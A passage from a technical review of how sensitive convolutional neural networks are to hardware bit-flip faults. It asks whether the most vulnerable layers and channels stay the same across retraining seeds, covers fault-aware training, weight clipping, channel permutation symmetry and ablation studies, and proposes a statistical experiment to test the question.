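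On average, the first convolution in VGG-11 accounted for 50.7 per cent of the damage, the second for 25.6 per cent and the third for 10.8 per cent, with the share falling to zero by the eighth. In ResNet-20, the first convolution and the first stage together accounted for 73 per cent. If the order of sensitivity were random for each seed, averaging over five networks would probably have flattened these profiles. The steady decline suggests that early layers were critical in most of the runs, which supports the architectural view.

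The order of the three most damaging parts of ResNet-20 is less certain. They were the second block of the first stage (27.0 per cent), the first convolution (23.9 per cent) and the first block of the first stage (21.5 per cent). Their order could have varied from seed to seed, and the average would not show it. The shares also depend on the search, which does not always choose the most damaging layer. In a small network with one convolution and four fully connected layers, Hector and colleagues found that the search concentrated on the last layer even though flips in the first would have done more harm.

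### Training that makes channels less critical

Changing the training recipe can alter tolerance far more than changing the seed did in these two studies. In fault-aware training, the program injects faults while the network learns. Zahid and colleagues did this by replacing randomly chosen channels with stuck values, which discourages the network from relying on any one channel. Their best version corrupted the output of only one layer in each epoch. The architecture and the other training settings stayed the same.

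Fault-aware training raised a one-bit network's accuracy from 50.83 to 81.26 per cent when the worst channel was stuck, and by half a percentage point when there were no faults. In a network trained on ImageNet, worst-case accuracy rose from 22.80 to 49.92 per cent.

Zahid and colleagues also counted how many channels a designer would have to triplicate in a network with two-bit weights and activations. To keep the error at or below 13.84 per cent with any single channel stuck, the standard network needed 278 triplicated channels and the fault-aware one needed two. The choice of target makes this contrast look especially large, because one of the fault-aware versions already had a worst-case error of 13.93 per cent with no triplication. But the standard network's worst-case error without triplication was about 32 per cent, so the improvement is still large.

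Ordinary training choices can have a similar effect. Channel dropout, which sets random channels to zero during training, gave a better worst-case result than fault-aware training in four of the five networks that Zahid and colleagues compared. The same architecture could therefore have very different numbers of critical channels depending on whether it was trained with channel dropout.

Neither result shows whether the channels' sensitivity ranking changed. The variance of accuracy across the stuck-channel tests in the one-bit network fell from 1.211 to 0.150, so the channels became much more alike in sensitivity. When channels are almost equally sensitive, small measurement errors can change their ranking, but the ranking also matters less to a designer.

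*Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) extends fault-aware training to much higher fault rates. It maps each weight to the nearest value that its faulty memory cells can hold and adds a penalty for faults during training. A VGG-13 tolerated stuck-bit rates of up to 20 per cent with 4-bit weights and up to 30 per cent with 3-bit weights. Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*, improved reliability under transient faults by up to a factor of ten. They changed the networks' design as well as their training, so the improvement cannot be credited to training alone.

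### Weight clipping and adversarial training

Weight clipping resets any weight outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range after each training step. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, using an 8-bit convolutional network with 5.5 million weights. With 1 per cent of the weight bits flipped, clipping the weights to ±0.05 reduced the test error from 32.05 to 7.18 per cent. Without faults, clipping raised the error from 4.32 to 5.44 per cent.

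Clipping weights to a smaller range makes each bit flip smaller, but that cannot fully explain why it helps. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor would also shrink the flips, leaving them just as large relative to the weights. Stutz and colleagues argue that clipping creates redundancy. Training rewards confident predictions, and a network with small weights can only make them by combining many weights, so no single weight matters much. To test this, they trained a clipped network to be less confident, using label smoothing. Its error at the same fault rate rose from 13.08 to 29.40 per cent, as expected if the pressure to make confident predictions creates the redundancy.

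Changing the training recipe can make a network less sensitive to weight faults but more sensitive to activation faults, even if the architecture stays the same. When Stutz and colleagues tightened the limits in per-layer clipping, the error with 1 per cent of weight bits flipped fell from 7.04 to 6.65 per cent, but the error with 0.5 per cent of activation bits flipped rose from 21.58 to 27.36 per cent.

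They also trained a network with one fixed pattern of bit errors, which affected 2.5 per cent of the bits. Its test error was 7.41 per cent with that pattern and 61.59 per cent with random patterns at the same rate. The architecture and fault rate were the same in both tests, and what the network had learned determined which faults it could withstand. This is one of the clearest results supporting the training-run view, although the network was trained on the exact faults it was later tested with, which does not happen in ordinary training.

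Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images that someone has altered slightly to cause mistakes, makes the network less tolerant of hardware faults. In *Mind the Scaling Factors*, Fasfous, Frickenstein and colleagues (2022) ran normally and adversarially trained ResNets on an FPGA version of NVIDIA's accelerator and flipped bits at the multiplier inputs. With adversarial training, the share of changed predictions, averaged over 90 fault settings, rose from 29 to 47 per cent for ResNet-20 and from 22 to 43 per cent for ResNet-56.

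The cause appears to be the quantisation scale. Adversarial training spread the networks' weights and activations over wider ranges, which made the scales of some layers up to seven times larger, so each bit flip there changed a value by more. Stronger weight decay brought the scales of the convolutional layers back to about their normal level. In ResNet-56, this reduced the share of predictions changed by activation faults from 56 to 42 per cent, but the share changed by weight faults stayed about the same (30 and 31 per cent). Uneven growth in the scales could change how the layers rank in sensitivity, but Fasfous and colleagues did not test this. They plot the scales for each layer but report failures only for whole networks.

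*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* reports a change in the same direction in a small convolutional network whose weights were stuck at zero. With 40 per cent of the weights faulty, the adversarially trained network averaged 70.4 per cent accuracy over five random initialisations, with a standard deviation of 31.1 points. The random choice of faulty weights may account for much of this spread, and the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the initialisation.

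### Recipes that change the layer profile

Most of these studies measure whole networks or worst cases, but a few show where in the network the change occurs. In *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025) penalised sharp curvature in the loss, so that changing a weight would raise the loss less. They then counted the weights where a single bit flip could lower accuracy by more than 10 per cent of its original value.

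| Network | Layers | Fragile weights, standard training | Fragile weights, curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Convolutional | 65.7% | 56.4% |
| LeNet | Fully connected | 47.8% | 35.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 40.1% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Fully connected | 44.9% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 38.2% | 32.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Fully connected | 37.6% | 32.2% |

In ResNet-18, the fully connected layer had a higher share of fragile weights than the convolutions after standard training, but a lower share after training with the penalty. The order stayed the same in LeNet, and the two types of layer were about equal both times in ResNet-50. The reversal in ResNet-18 shows that training can change at least a coarse ranking of layers. But Pranto and colleagues give only one count for each network and recipe, so the penalty and chance differences between training runs could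 both have contributed.

Hector and colleagues found an even larger shift in a fully connected network for handwritten digits. With a learning rate of 0.01, all the damage from the chosen flips came from the last layer. With a rate of 0.1, the second layer accounted for 66 per cent of the damage and the last for 21 per cent. The same change in learning rate had no visible effect on the number of flips that ResNet-20 needed, so the result may not apply to convolutional networks.

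Rahaman and Bhunia made convolutional networks less sensitive by training them for ten extra epochs with a penalty on outlying weights and large gradients. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, this cut the number of weights above the original threshold for high sensitivity by a factor of 5 to 13, and accuracy fell by at most half a point. In tests with real bit flips in a ResNet-18, it reduced the average rise in loss per flip in the 100 worst weights from 0.031 to 0.009.

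In that ResNet-18, the deep layers lost all their highly sensitive weights, but the first convolution kept 92 per cent of its own. Four fifths of the highly sensitive weights left in the network were in the first convolution or the first stage. Rahaman and Bhunia say this is because the first convolution had no large outliers to remove, and its gradients could not shrink without changing what the network computes, since every image passes through it. So the recipe greatly changed the sensitivity profile but left the early layers critical, much as the architectural view would predict.

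*SANAI* also found that the damage was concentrated in part of a ResNet-18. The layers containing the most sensitive 1 per cent of weights made up about a quarter of the network. Protecting them kept accuracy at 95 per cent when errors struck 6 per cent of their bits, and protecting more layers brought no further gain.

### From a new recipe to a new seed

Fault-aware training and weight clipping show that the architecture alone does not determine sensitivity, but they change the training recipe, so they don't test the effect of changing only the seed. A penalty on large weights, for example, pushes every training run in the same direction. Networks trained with that penalty and different seeds could therefore all share the same new sensitivity profile, which the architecture and recipe would determine together. An engineer who retrains with the same recipe needs to know how much the seed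 matters.

Rahaman and Bhunia repeated one of their ResNet-18 experiments with three seeds. The share of highly sensitive weights was almost identical, at 0.113 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.003, but the networks differed in how many bit flips they could withstand. With error correction on the most sensitive 1 per cent of weights, all three kept 94 per cent accuracy after 300 of the most damaging flips that a search could find. After 500, two still had 94 per cent accuracy, but the third had fallen to chance. All three started from the same trained network, so three full training runs might have differed more.

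Overall tolerance is a poor guide to the profile for a simple mathematical reason. When flips are rare enough not to interact, the expected rise in a network's error is roughly

$$\Delta E \approx p\sum_{l} N_l\,s_l$$

where *p* is the bit error rate, *N*ₗ is the number of stored bits in layer *l* and *s*ₗ is the average rise in error from one flip there. The highest tolerable rate is the permitted rise divided by the sum, so it depends on the total over all layers and not on how the total divides between them.

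Suppose three layers contribute 6, 3 and 1 to the sum, for a total of 10. If retraining changes the contributions to 24, 12 and 4, the total rises to 40, so the network tolerates only a quarter of the original bit error rate, but the layers keep their order. If retraining changes them to 6, 3 and 31, the tolerable rate is again a quarter of the original, but the least critical layer becomes the most critical. If retraining changes them to 1, 3 and 6, the tolerable rate stays the same, but the order is reversed.

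The fourfold variation that Pyne and colleagues found, and their close agreement at the 10 per cent limit, could both occur whether the profile stayed stable or was reordered. The error models that Mahmoud and colleagues compared gave nearly the same profile of feature maps, even though single bit flips produced a lower total vulnerability in AlexNet than replacing whole values at random. The level of vulnerability can therefore change while the profile stays nearly the same. But all of these errors were tested on the same trained weights, so the comparison does not show whether retraining would change the profile.

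## Why layers and channels may have different answers

A layer has a fixed place in the architecture, but a channel's number within its layer is only a label. Training with a new seed should therefore produce a different list of critical channel numbers, even if the ranking of layers by sensitivity stays the same.

### Why no channel number is special

The argument rests on three premises, which concern the network, its starting weights and its training.

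Hidden channels can trade places without changing the network's output. Suppose someone swaps filters 17 and 40 of a layer, together with their biases, and then swaps the slices that read channels 17 and 40 in every filter of the next layer. ReLU and pooling act on each channel separately, so the next layer adds up the same products in a different order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write this for any reordering as

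$$W'_l = P\,W_l,\qquad b'_l = P\,b_l,\qquad W'_{l+1} = W_{l+1}P^{\top}$$

where *P* is a matrix that reorders the channels of layer *l* and *P*ᵀ reverses the reordering. A layer with 64 channels has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders. For a whole ResNet-50, Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ equivalent versions.

Training programs normally draw the starting weights of all filters in a layer independently from the same distribution, so any set of starting weights θ is as likely as πθ, the same weights with the channels reordered.

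The optimiser also applies the same rule to every channel. Reordering the channels leaves the loss unchanged and merely reorders the gradient, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

$$\pi\theta - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\pi\theta) = \pi\big(\theta - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\big)$$

If a second run starts from the same initial weights, but with the channels within a layer reordered, and sees the same images in the same order, it ends with the same trained network, with its channels reordered in the same way. If channel 17 is critical in the first network, channel 40 may be the critical one in the second, and the two runs were equally likely.

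Before training, therefore, every channel in the layer has the same chance of becoming critical. Ainsworth and colleagues write that which of the equivalent networks a run reaches is "determined only by random seed".

Layers can't trade places in this way. They often differ in size, and swapping even two layers of equal size changes what the network computes. The architecture can therefore make one layer more sensitive than another before training starts, though this argument doesn't prove that it does. Two networks can also compute the same function but have different layer profiles. For example, doubling a filter's weights and bias and halving the next layer's weights for that channel leaves the output of a ReLU network unchanged. But it may widen the range that the first layer's number format has to cover, and so make the errors from bit flips there larger.

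### The overlap that chance predicts

Suppose an engineer hardens the ten most critical of a layer's 64 channels and then retrains with a new seed. Each hardened channel has a 10 in 64 chance of being among the new top ten, so the expected overlap is

$$\frac{10 \times 10}{64} \approx 1.6$$

Two independent lists of the top *k* channels out of *N* share *k*²/*N* channels on average. If the ten channels on each list are effectively a random draw, the two lists share no channels 16 per cent of the time, one 35 per cent of the time and two 31 per cent of the time. They share four or more about 4 per cent of the time, so four shared channels in a single pair of runs would be only weak evidence against chance.

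The same rule helps in judging substitutes for fault injection. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, compared the largest 10 per cent of a network's individual weights with the 10 per cent whose removal changed accuracy most. The two sets shared at most about 25 per cent of their weights, against the 10 per cent expected by chance, so a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

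Pyne et al. and Hector et al. trained convolutional networks with different seeds but did not compare lists of critical channels. Research on language models offers only an analogy, because these models are transformers and the measurements concern large activations instead of faults. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) studied channels whose values grow far beyond the rest. Three versions of the model Pythia-410m, trained with different seeds, had no channel in common among their top three. Within a run, the top three stayed the same from about step 4,000 of 143,000 onward. The layer where these activations first appeared also varied with the seed.

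Two runs of a smaller model did share one of their top three channels, number 399. In a layer with at least 400 channels, two runs would have such a match by chance at most about 2 per cent of the time. This is only one match, but it shows why the prediction needs testing.

### Where the symmetry breaks

The input's colour channels and the network's final outputs have fixed meanings. Input channel 1 is red and output 3 stands for the same class in every training run, so a fault in either could do similar damage each time. The first layer's output channels are not among these exceptions, because they are hidden channels like any others.

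Grouped convolutions split a layer's filters into groups, each of which reads only some of the input channels. The original AlexNet used them to run on two graphics processors. Channels can still be swapped within a group, and identical groups can be swapped whole, if the neighbouring layers allow it. Every channel number is then still equally likely to be critical, and the expected overlap remains *k*²/*N*. But critical channels may cluster in one group, which makes both very small and very large overlaps more common.

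Skip connections tie the channels of several layers together. Channel 17 of a block's output is the sum of channel 17 on the main path and channel 17 on the skip path, so any reordering of channels has to apply to both paths and to every other block in the same stage. Before training, no channel number is more likely than another to become important, but once training makes channel 17 important, it may be critical in several layers at once. Finding the same overlap in three tied layers therefore does not count as three independent observations.

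In some small ResNets, the architecture makes certain channel positions differ from others in every training run. When the number of channels doubles between stages, the skip path copies the earlier signal into some channels and fills the rest with zeros, which avoids an extra convolution.

The training recipe can also break the symmetry. Ordered dropout always removes channels from the end, which trains the network to put the most important information in the first channels. Training on one fixed pattern of bit errors, as Stutz and colleagues did, also treats some positions differently from others. Removing channels at random does not favour any position.

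Runs that share their starting weights are not independent, so their channel numbers may agree. *RandomOut*, a 2016 study of a small network for finding craters, reports that training on different examples with the same seed produced almost identical filters, while changing the seed produced drastically different ones. But a shared start does not guarantee agreement. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that even extremely small disturbances early in training made otherwise identical runs diverge, though disturbances quickly had less effect as training went on.

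Continuing from trained weights preserves far more of the channel ranking than training from scratch. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026), a study of networks that model atoms, scored the importance of 128 channels before and after retraining from inherited weights. Of the 16 most important channels, 14 stayed in the top 16, compared with two expected by chance. If convolutional networks behave similarly, a company could keep most of its list of critical channels when it trains an existing network further, but not when it starts again from random weights.

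Channels can take on different roles without random starting weights. In *Beyond Signal Propagation*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) started a deep convolutional network with identical features by setting almost all its weights to zero. The network still reached high accuracy because graphics processors perform their operations slightly differently each time, and these differences were enough to separate the channels. To reproduce a channel profile, an experimenter may therefore need to make the processor's operations repeatable as well as fix the seed.

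### Sensitive multipliers after retraining

An accelerator assigns a layer's channels to its multipliers. On a chip with eight MAC units of eight multipliers each, for example, each unit might compute every eighth filter, and each multiplier within it might handle every eighth input channel. In a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels, one multiplier would then handle eight input channels in each of eight filters, or 64 of the layer's 4,096 filter slices.

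If the assignment follows channel numbers, a new seed gives each multiplier a new set of learned slices. In this layer, a fault in any of the 64 multipliers causes the same expected damage, so the map of sensitive multipliers should mostly change with the seed. The multiplier that ranked first would have only a 1 in 64 chance of ranking first again. Masar and colleagues measured their heat map for one trained network, so it cannot be used to test this prediction.

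When a layer leaves multipliers idle, the architecture can make some positions more sensitive than others. With three colour channels and one input channel per multiplier, the first layer would use three multipliers in each unit and leave five idle. Forcing an idle multiplier's product to 0 does nothing, so the busy positions would stand out after every retraining. Forcing it to 1 could still corrupt the sum, unless the chip ignores idle multipliers. The final layer can also create a lasting imbalance because, with ten classes and eight units, two units compute two classes each and the other six compute one.

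Effects that come from the circuit itself should also persist. In Tonetto and colleagues' simulation, for example, control-signal errors travelled down the columns, and reordering the channels does not change that path.

Engineers can also use the symmetry, since they can reorder channels without changing the network's output. *RescueSNN* (2023), a method for spiking networks, whose units communicate by pulses, can assign weights and operations to avoid hardware columns with faulty neurons. A convolutional accelerator could have a fixed set of hardened multipliers, and software could reorder the channels after each retraining so that the most critical ones use them. The chip would need no redesign. But engineers would still need to run a new fault-injection campaign each time to find the critical channels, and layers tied by skip connections would have to share one channel order.

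### Matching channels by what they detect

Even if the most sensitive channels have different index numbers in each run, the damage could be equally concentrated, with ten channels out of 64 causing most of it every time. Channels that detect the same feature could also be equally sensitive in different runs. To test this second possibility, an experimenter first has to match channels across runs by the feature they detect.

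The usual method compares activations. The experimenter runs the same images through networks A and B and records the values of every channel at every position. For channel *i* of A, with activation *X*ᵢ, and channel *j* of B, with activation *Y*ⱼ, the correlation is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(X_i-\mu_i)(Y_j-\nu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\tau_j}$$

where μᵢ and νⱼ are the means and σᵢ and τⱼ the standard deviations. A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Pairing the best match first can go wrong. If channel A1 correlates 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 correlates 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2, starting with A1 and B1 gives a total of 1.0, but pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65.

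Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, applied this to four networks based on AlexNet, trained on ImageNet from different random starts. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.65 to 58.84 per cent, but many of their channels had no close counterpart. For two of the networks, the results by layer were:

| Convolutional layer | Channels | Share with no match above 0.5 | Approximate number with a match |
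|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96 | 17% | 80 |
| Second | 256 | 37% | 161 |
| Third | 384 | 63% | 142 |
| Fourth | 384 | 92% | 31 |
| Fifth | 256 | 75% | 64 |

A channel may have no match in another network even when both networks represent the same feature. For example, one network may use six filters to represent faces and another five, which leaves one filter unmatched. When Li and colleagues predicted each channel from a small combination of channels in the other network, they needed an average of 4.7 channels in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) also points out that different models may arrange the same features differently across their units. One critical channel in one network could therefore correspond to several less critical channels in another.

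A good match does not guarantee equal sensitivity either. Correlation ignores the size of the activations, which affects how much damage a fault does. In the second layer of one network, Li and colleagues found a channel that responded to horizontal lines with an average activation of 121.8. Similar channels in two other networks averaged about 27, and the fourth network had no such channel among its eight most active.

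The overall spread of activations was much more stable. When Li and colleagues sorted each network's channels from most to least active, the four curves nearly coincided, although different features ranked highest. The extremes still varied, with the second layer's most active channel averaging from 49 in one network to 120 in another. Sensitivity to faults may follow the same pattern, with a similar sorted profile in each run but different channels at the top. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues measured activity, not damage.

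Work on merging networks gives a stricter test of matching. Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks usually gives a poor network, because channels with the same number have different roles in each. Ainsworth and colleagues reordered one network's channels to match the other's and could then blend two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 in any proportion without raising the loss above that of the originals. On ImageNet, the loss still rose somewhat. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) repeated the approach and found a much bigger drop in performance than Ainsworth and colleagues reported. Poor matching may not explain all of the drop, since *Model Merging* (2026) notes that differences in activation statistics can degrade the merged network even after a good alignment.

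Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, came closer to testing whether a list of important parts survives a new seed. They trained a network, removed its smallest weights in several rounds, and recorded which positions remained. They then trained a sparse network from a different seed, using this list of positions (the mask) either unchanged or reordered to fit the new network's channels. For comparison, they trained the original network with its own mask. The table gives the test accuracy with 90 per cent of the weights removed, when sparse training began from weights saved at epoch 25.

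| Network and dataset | Original seed, own mask | New seed, mask unchanged | New seed, mask reordered | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.43% | 88.78% | 89.97% | 45% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 96.19% | 95.66% | 96.11% | 85% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 90.91% | 89.80% | 90.76% | 86% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 70.74% | 64.77% | 66.37% | 27% |

Reordering helped in all four cases, so part of the mask depends on the channels' functions rather than their numbering. It helped least on ImageNet, where Adnan and colleagues suspect that the matching was inaccurate. The mask selects weights by magnitude, which is a poor guide to the damage a fault would do, so the experiment supports the matching method more than any claim about sensitivity.

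Layers are easier to match across independently trained networks than channels are. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a review of this research, early layers tend to correspond to early layers and late layers to late ones. Individual channels match less closely, but still clearly better than chance.

### Removing channels in networks with different seeds

To find out what parts of a network do, machine-learning researchers ablate channels, which means holding them at zero as a stuck-at-0 fault would.

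*On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) trained 200 convolutional networks with the same 11-layer architecture on CIFAR-10, varying the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. It then set feature maps to zero one after another, in random order, and tracked the accuracy. The five networks that did best on new images lost less accuracy as maps were removed than the five that did worst, and the 200 networks seemed to fall into separate clusters by how heavily they relied on single maps.

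The same architecture can therefore produce networks that differ in their tolerance to lost channels, so the concentration of damage is less likely to be constant. But Morcos and colleagues varied the learning rate to get a range of accuracies, so the seed may account for only part of the difference. They also removed channels in random orders, which gives a curve for the whole network rather than a ranking of its channels.

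Their results for layers are more consistent. Removing units from early layers did more harm than removing them from late layers in all three types of network they tested: a small fully connected network, the CIFAR-10 network and a ResNet trained on ImageNet. The pattern did not hold in a pre-trained VGG-19, where Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed groups of similar filters and found that two of the deeper convolutions were the most critical.

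Morcos and colleagues also found that a feature map's preference for one class was a poor predictor of its importance. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the more selective maps tended to matter less. Faults in two channels may therefore do unequal damage even if both channels respond to cats. The choice of damage measure also matters. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that most units contribute mainly to a few classes, so a channel can be critical for recognising pedestrians but barely affect average accuracy.

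The most direct comparison of seeds uses a much simpler network. Meyes and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 20 units in its first hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing unit 6 lowered it by 1.4. They then trained 20 more networks from different starting weights and removed each of their 400 first-layer units, one at a time.

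In almost all the networks, the more a unit's incoming weights had changed during training, the more removing it reduced accuracy. The networks also tended to concentrate some digits, such as 1 and 4, in fewer units than others, such as 2. But the details varied so much that Meyes and colleagues call the selectivity "rather unique to each network".

They did not report whether unit 12 was critical in the other 20 networks. If the symmetry argument is right, unit 12 would rank first in about one of them, and averaging the damage for each unit number over many seeds would give 20 nearly equal values.

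## How to test whether a profile survives retraining

No published study appears to have compared the hardware-fault profiles of layers or channels in networks that differ only in their random seed. Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Benchmark Suite for Resilience Assessment of Deep Learning Models*. They injected the same 16,627 stuck-at faults into the same weight positions of five ResNet-20 networks, all trained on CIFAR-10 to about 91 per cent accuracy. The share of wrong predictions differed by 0.28 percentage points between two of the networks, or 465,556 predictions out of 166 million.

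The same faults can therefore have different effects in networks with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy. However, the five networks came from different training implementations, so they may have differed in training recipe as well as seed. The comparison also gives only one figure per network. Splitting that figure by layer would not help much, because a random sample of this size puts only about 27 faults in the first layer of ResNet-20.

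The missing experiment needs no new tools, and Pyne and colleagues could have run a version of it on their 20 networks.

### Networks, faults and cost

The experiment should cover several architectures whose profiles probably differ, such as a VGG, a ResNet and a MobileNet. Each needs many training runs with the same recipe. A single seed usually sets both the starting weights and the data order, but an experimenter can set them separately. Combining five sets of starting weights with five data orders gives 25 networks per architecture. If networks that share only their starting weights have similar profiles, but networks that share only their data order do not, the starting weights account for most of the difference between runs. At least one combination should be trained twice, because tiny differences in GPU arithmetic can also make two runs produce different networks.

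Injecting more faults into one network still gives results for only one training run. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of pruning in intrusion-detection networks, treats seeds as the unit of replication. It keeps the data split fixed and prunes five independently trained networks. The pruned networks share only about 12 per cent of their surviving weights, so they are distinct networks. The study counts a class as damaged by pruning only if the damage passes a set threshold in at least three of the five. A fault-injection study could define a critical layer in the same way.

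All the networks should be tested with the same faults. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) does this by simulating 50 chips. For each chip, the simulation draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every stored bit and flips the bit if its number is at most the bit error rate *p*. Each chip's numbers stay the same for every network, and raising *p* only adds errors to the existing ones. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* attributes its large spread over five runs to the pattern of faulty weights, but the starting weights also changed from run to run. Testing every network with every fault pattern would have separated the effect of the fault pattern from that of the starting weights.

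Weight inputs and activation inputs need separate fault-injection campaigns and separate profiles. Ideally, both campaigns inject faults at the same bit positions in the two input registers of the same multipliers. If the correlation between one network's weight and activation profiles is then lower than the correlation between the weight profiles of two networks trained from different seeds, the choice of input affects the ranking more than retraining does.

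The score should be the share of faults that change a prediction. It should not be weighted by how much arithmetic the layer does, because that would make the profiles look stable however the weights changed. Restricting the test to images that all 25 networks classify correctly would leave mostly easy images, so it may be better to use every image and compare each network's predictions with and without the fault.

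Such an experiment is feasible for small networks. Bires and colleagues measured all the layers of ResNet8 with 79,426 weight injections in an hour and a half, while the conventional sampling plan took 753,050 injections and 14 hours 34 minutes. With another 28 minutes for activations, measuring 25 networks twice would take about 98 hours. With conventional sampling, the weight campaigns alone would take about 30 days. However, the faster method chooses faults according to each network's values, so it cannot use the same fault list for all of them.

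### Separating the layers from the runs

A simple statistical model divides each score into parts:

$$y_{lrm} = \mu + L_l + R_r + (LR)_{lr} + \varepsilon_{lrm}$$

Here *y* is the score of layer *l* in training run *r* on the *m*-th repetition of the campaign, and μ is the mean of all scores. The layer effect *L* is how far a layer's average score over all runs lies above or below that mean. The run effect *R* is how fragile one trained network is overall. The interaction *LR* is how far a layer's score in one run departs from what the layer and run effects predict, and ε is measurement noise.

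If the architecture determines which layers are sensitive, layer effects should be large and the interaction between layer and training run small. If the training run determines it, the interaction should be large, because each run would have its own critical layers. Large run effects are compatible with both views, so the fourfold differences in tolerance between seeds are not evidence for one over the other. The same model works for channels within a layer. By the symmetry argument, a channel's number should have almost no effect, and nearly all the variation between channels should be interaction.

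The following invented scores are the percentages of faults in each of four layers that change the network's prediction, for three training seeds. The last three columns contain the same scores for seeds 2 and 3, but assigned to different layers.

| Layer | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Seed 2, reordered | Seed 3, reordered | Mean with reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 5.7 |
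| B | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 6.3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 13 | 7.3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4.7 |
| Mean | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

In the original version, the squared distances of the twelve scores from the overall mean of 6 add up to 182. The layer means lie 6, 0, −2 and −4 from the overall mean, and each covers three seeds, so the layers account for

$$3 \times (6^2 + 0^2 + 2^2 + 4^2) = 168$$

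or 92 per cent of the total. The seeds account for 4 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 8, or 4 per cent, and the remaining 6, or 3 per cent, is interaction and noise. After the reordering, the layers' share falls to 6 per cent and the remainder rises to 89 per cent.

Three seeds are too few for a real test. If every run ranked the layers at random, the layers' share in a table like this would average 32 per cent, because the mean of three random scores varies a lot. With 25 seeds, the average would fall to about 4 per cent.

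With only one score per layer and seed, the experimenter cannot distinguish the interaction between layer and seed from noise. Repeating each campaign with new faults on the same network measures how much scores vary from noise alone. The experimenter can then subtract that variance from the variance left after accounting for the separate effects of layer and seed.

The scale of the scores also affects the result. If retraining multiplies every layer's damage by four, the ranking is unchanged, but the gaps between layers grow and the model shows an interaction between layer and run. Taking logarithms first turns the common factor into a run effect. Zero has no logarithm, so a profile with many harmless layers needs either a small constant added to every score or a comparison of ranks instead.

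### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two profiles agree on the order of *n* layers. If *d* is the difference between a layer's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse, and unrelated rankings average 0. In the invented table, seed 1 and the original seed 2 have a correlation of 1. After the reordering, the ranks differ by 3, 1, 1 and 1, so the correlation is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. Two random rankings of four layers agree completely one time in 24, so deeper networks are a much more convincing test.

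Rank correlation gives a swap at the bottom of the list as much weight as one at the top, but a designer mostly cares about the layers or channels that need protection. Top-*k* overlap counts how many of the *k* most critical entries in one profile are also among the *k* most critical in the other. For channels, the experimenter should calculate this overlap twice, first pairing channels by number and then by what they detect, and compare each result with the overlap expected by chance.

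Top-*k* overlap has a sharp cut-off, which is a weakness when scores are close. If the tenth and eleventh channels have almost equal scores, a trivial change swaps them. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar problem in privacy research with identifying vulnerable training examples, meaning those whose presence in the data an outsider could detect. Examples near the threshold moved on and off the vulnerable list when the model was retrained, and runs agreed little on which examples belonged there. Reporting the overlap for several values of *k* would show whether a result depends on the cut-off.

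Measurement noise lowers both statistics. To find out by how much, the experimenter measures one network twice with independent fault lists. The correlation between its two profiles is called the reliability, and it sets a noise ceiling. If both networks' profiles have a reliability of 0.7, even two networks with identical true profiles would show a correlation of only about 0.7. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities:

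$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.7}} \approx 0.86$$

An observed correlation of 0.6 between two training runs might look like moderate agreement, but here most of the disagreement comes from the measurement.

This correction assumes that the errors in the two profiles are independent. If both networks are tested with the same sample of faults, a layer that happens to receive unusually harmful ones will score too high in both, which inflates the correlation. Running two fault lists, X and Y, on every network avoids this problem. Comparing X with Y on the same network gives the reliability, and comparing network 1 on X with network 2 on Y gives a correlation free of shared sampling errors. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for rank correlations. It can also give impossible values. With reliabilities of 0.5, the example would give a correlation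 of 1.2, which suggests that the reliabilities are too low by chance or that the errors are not independent.

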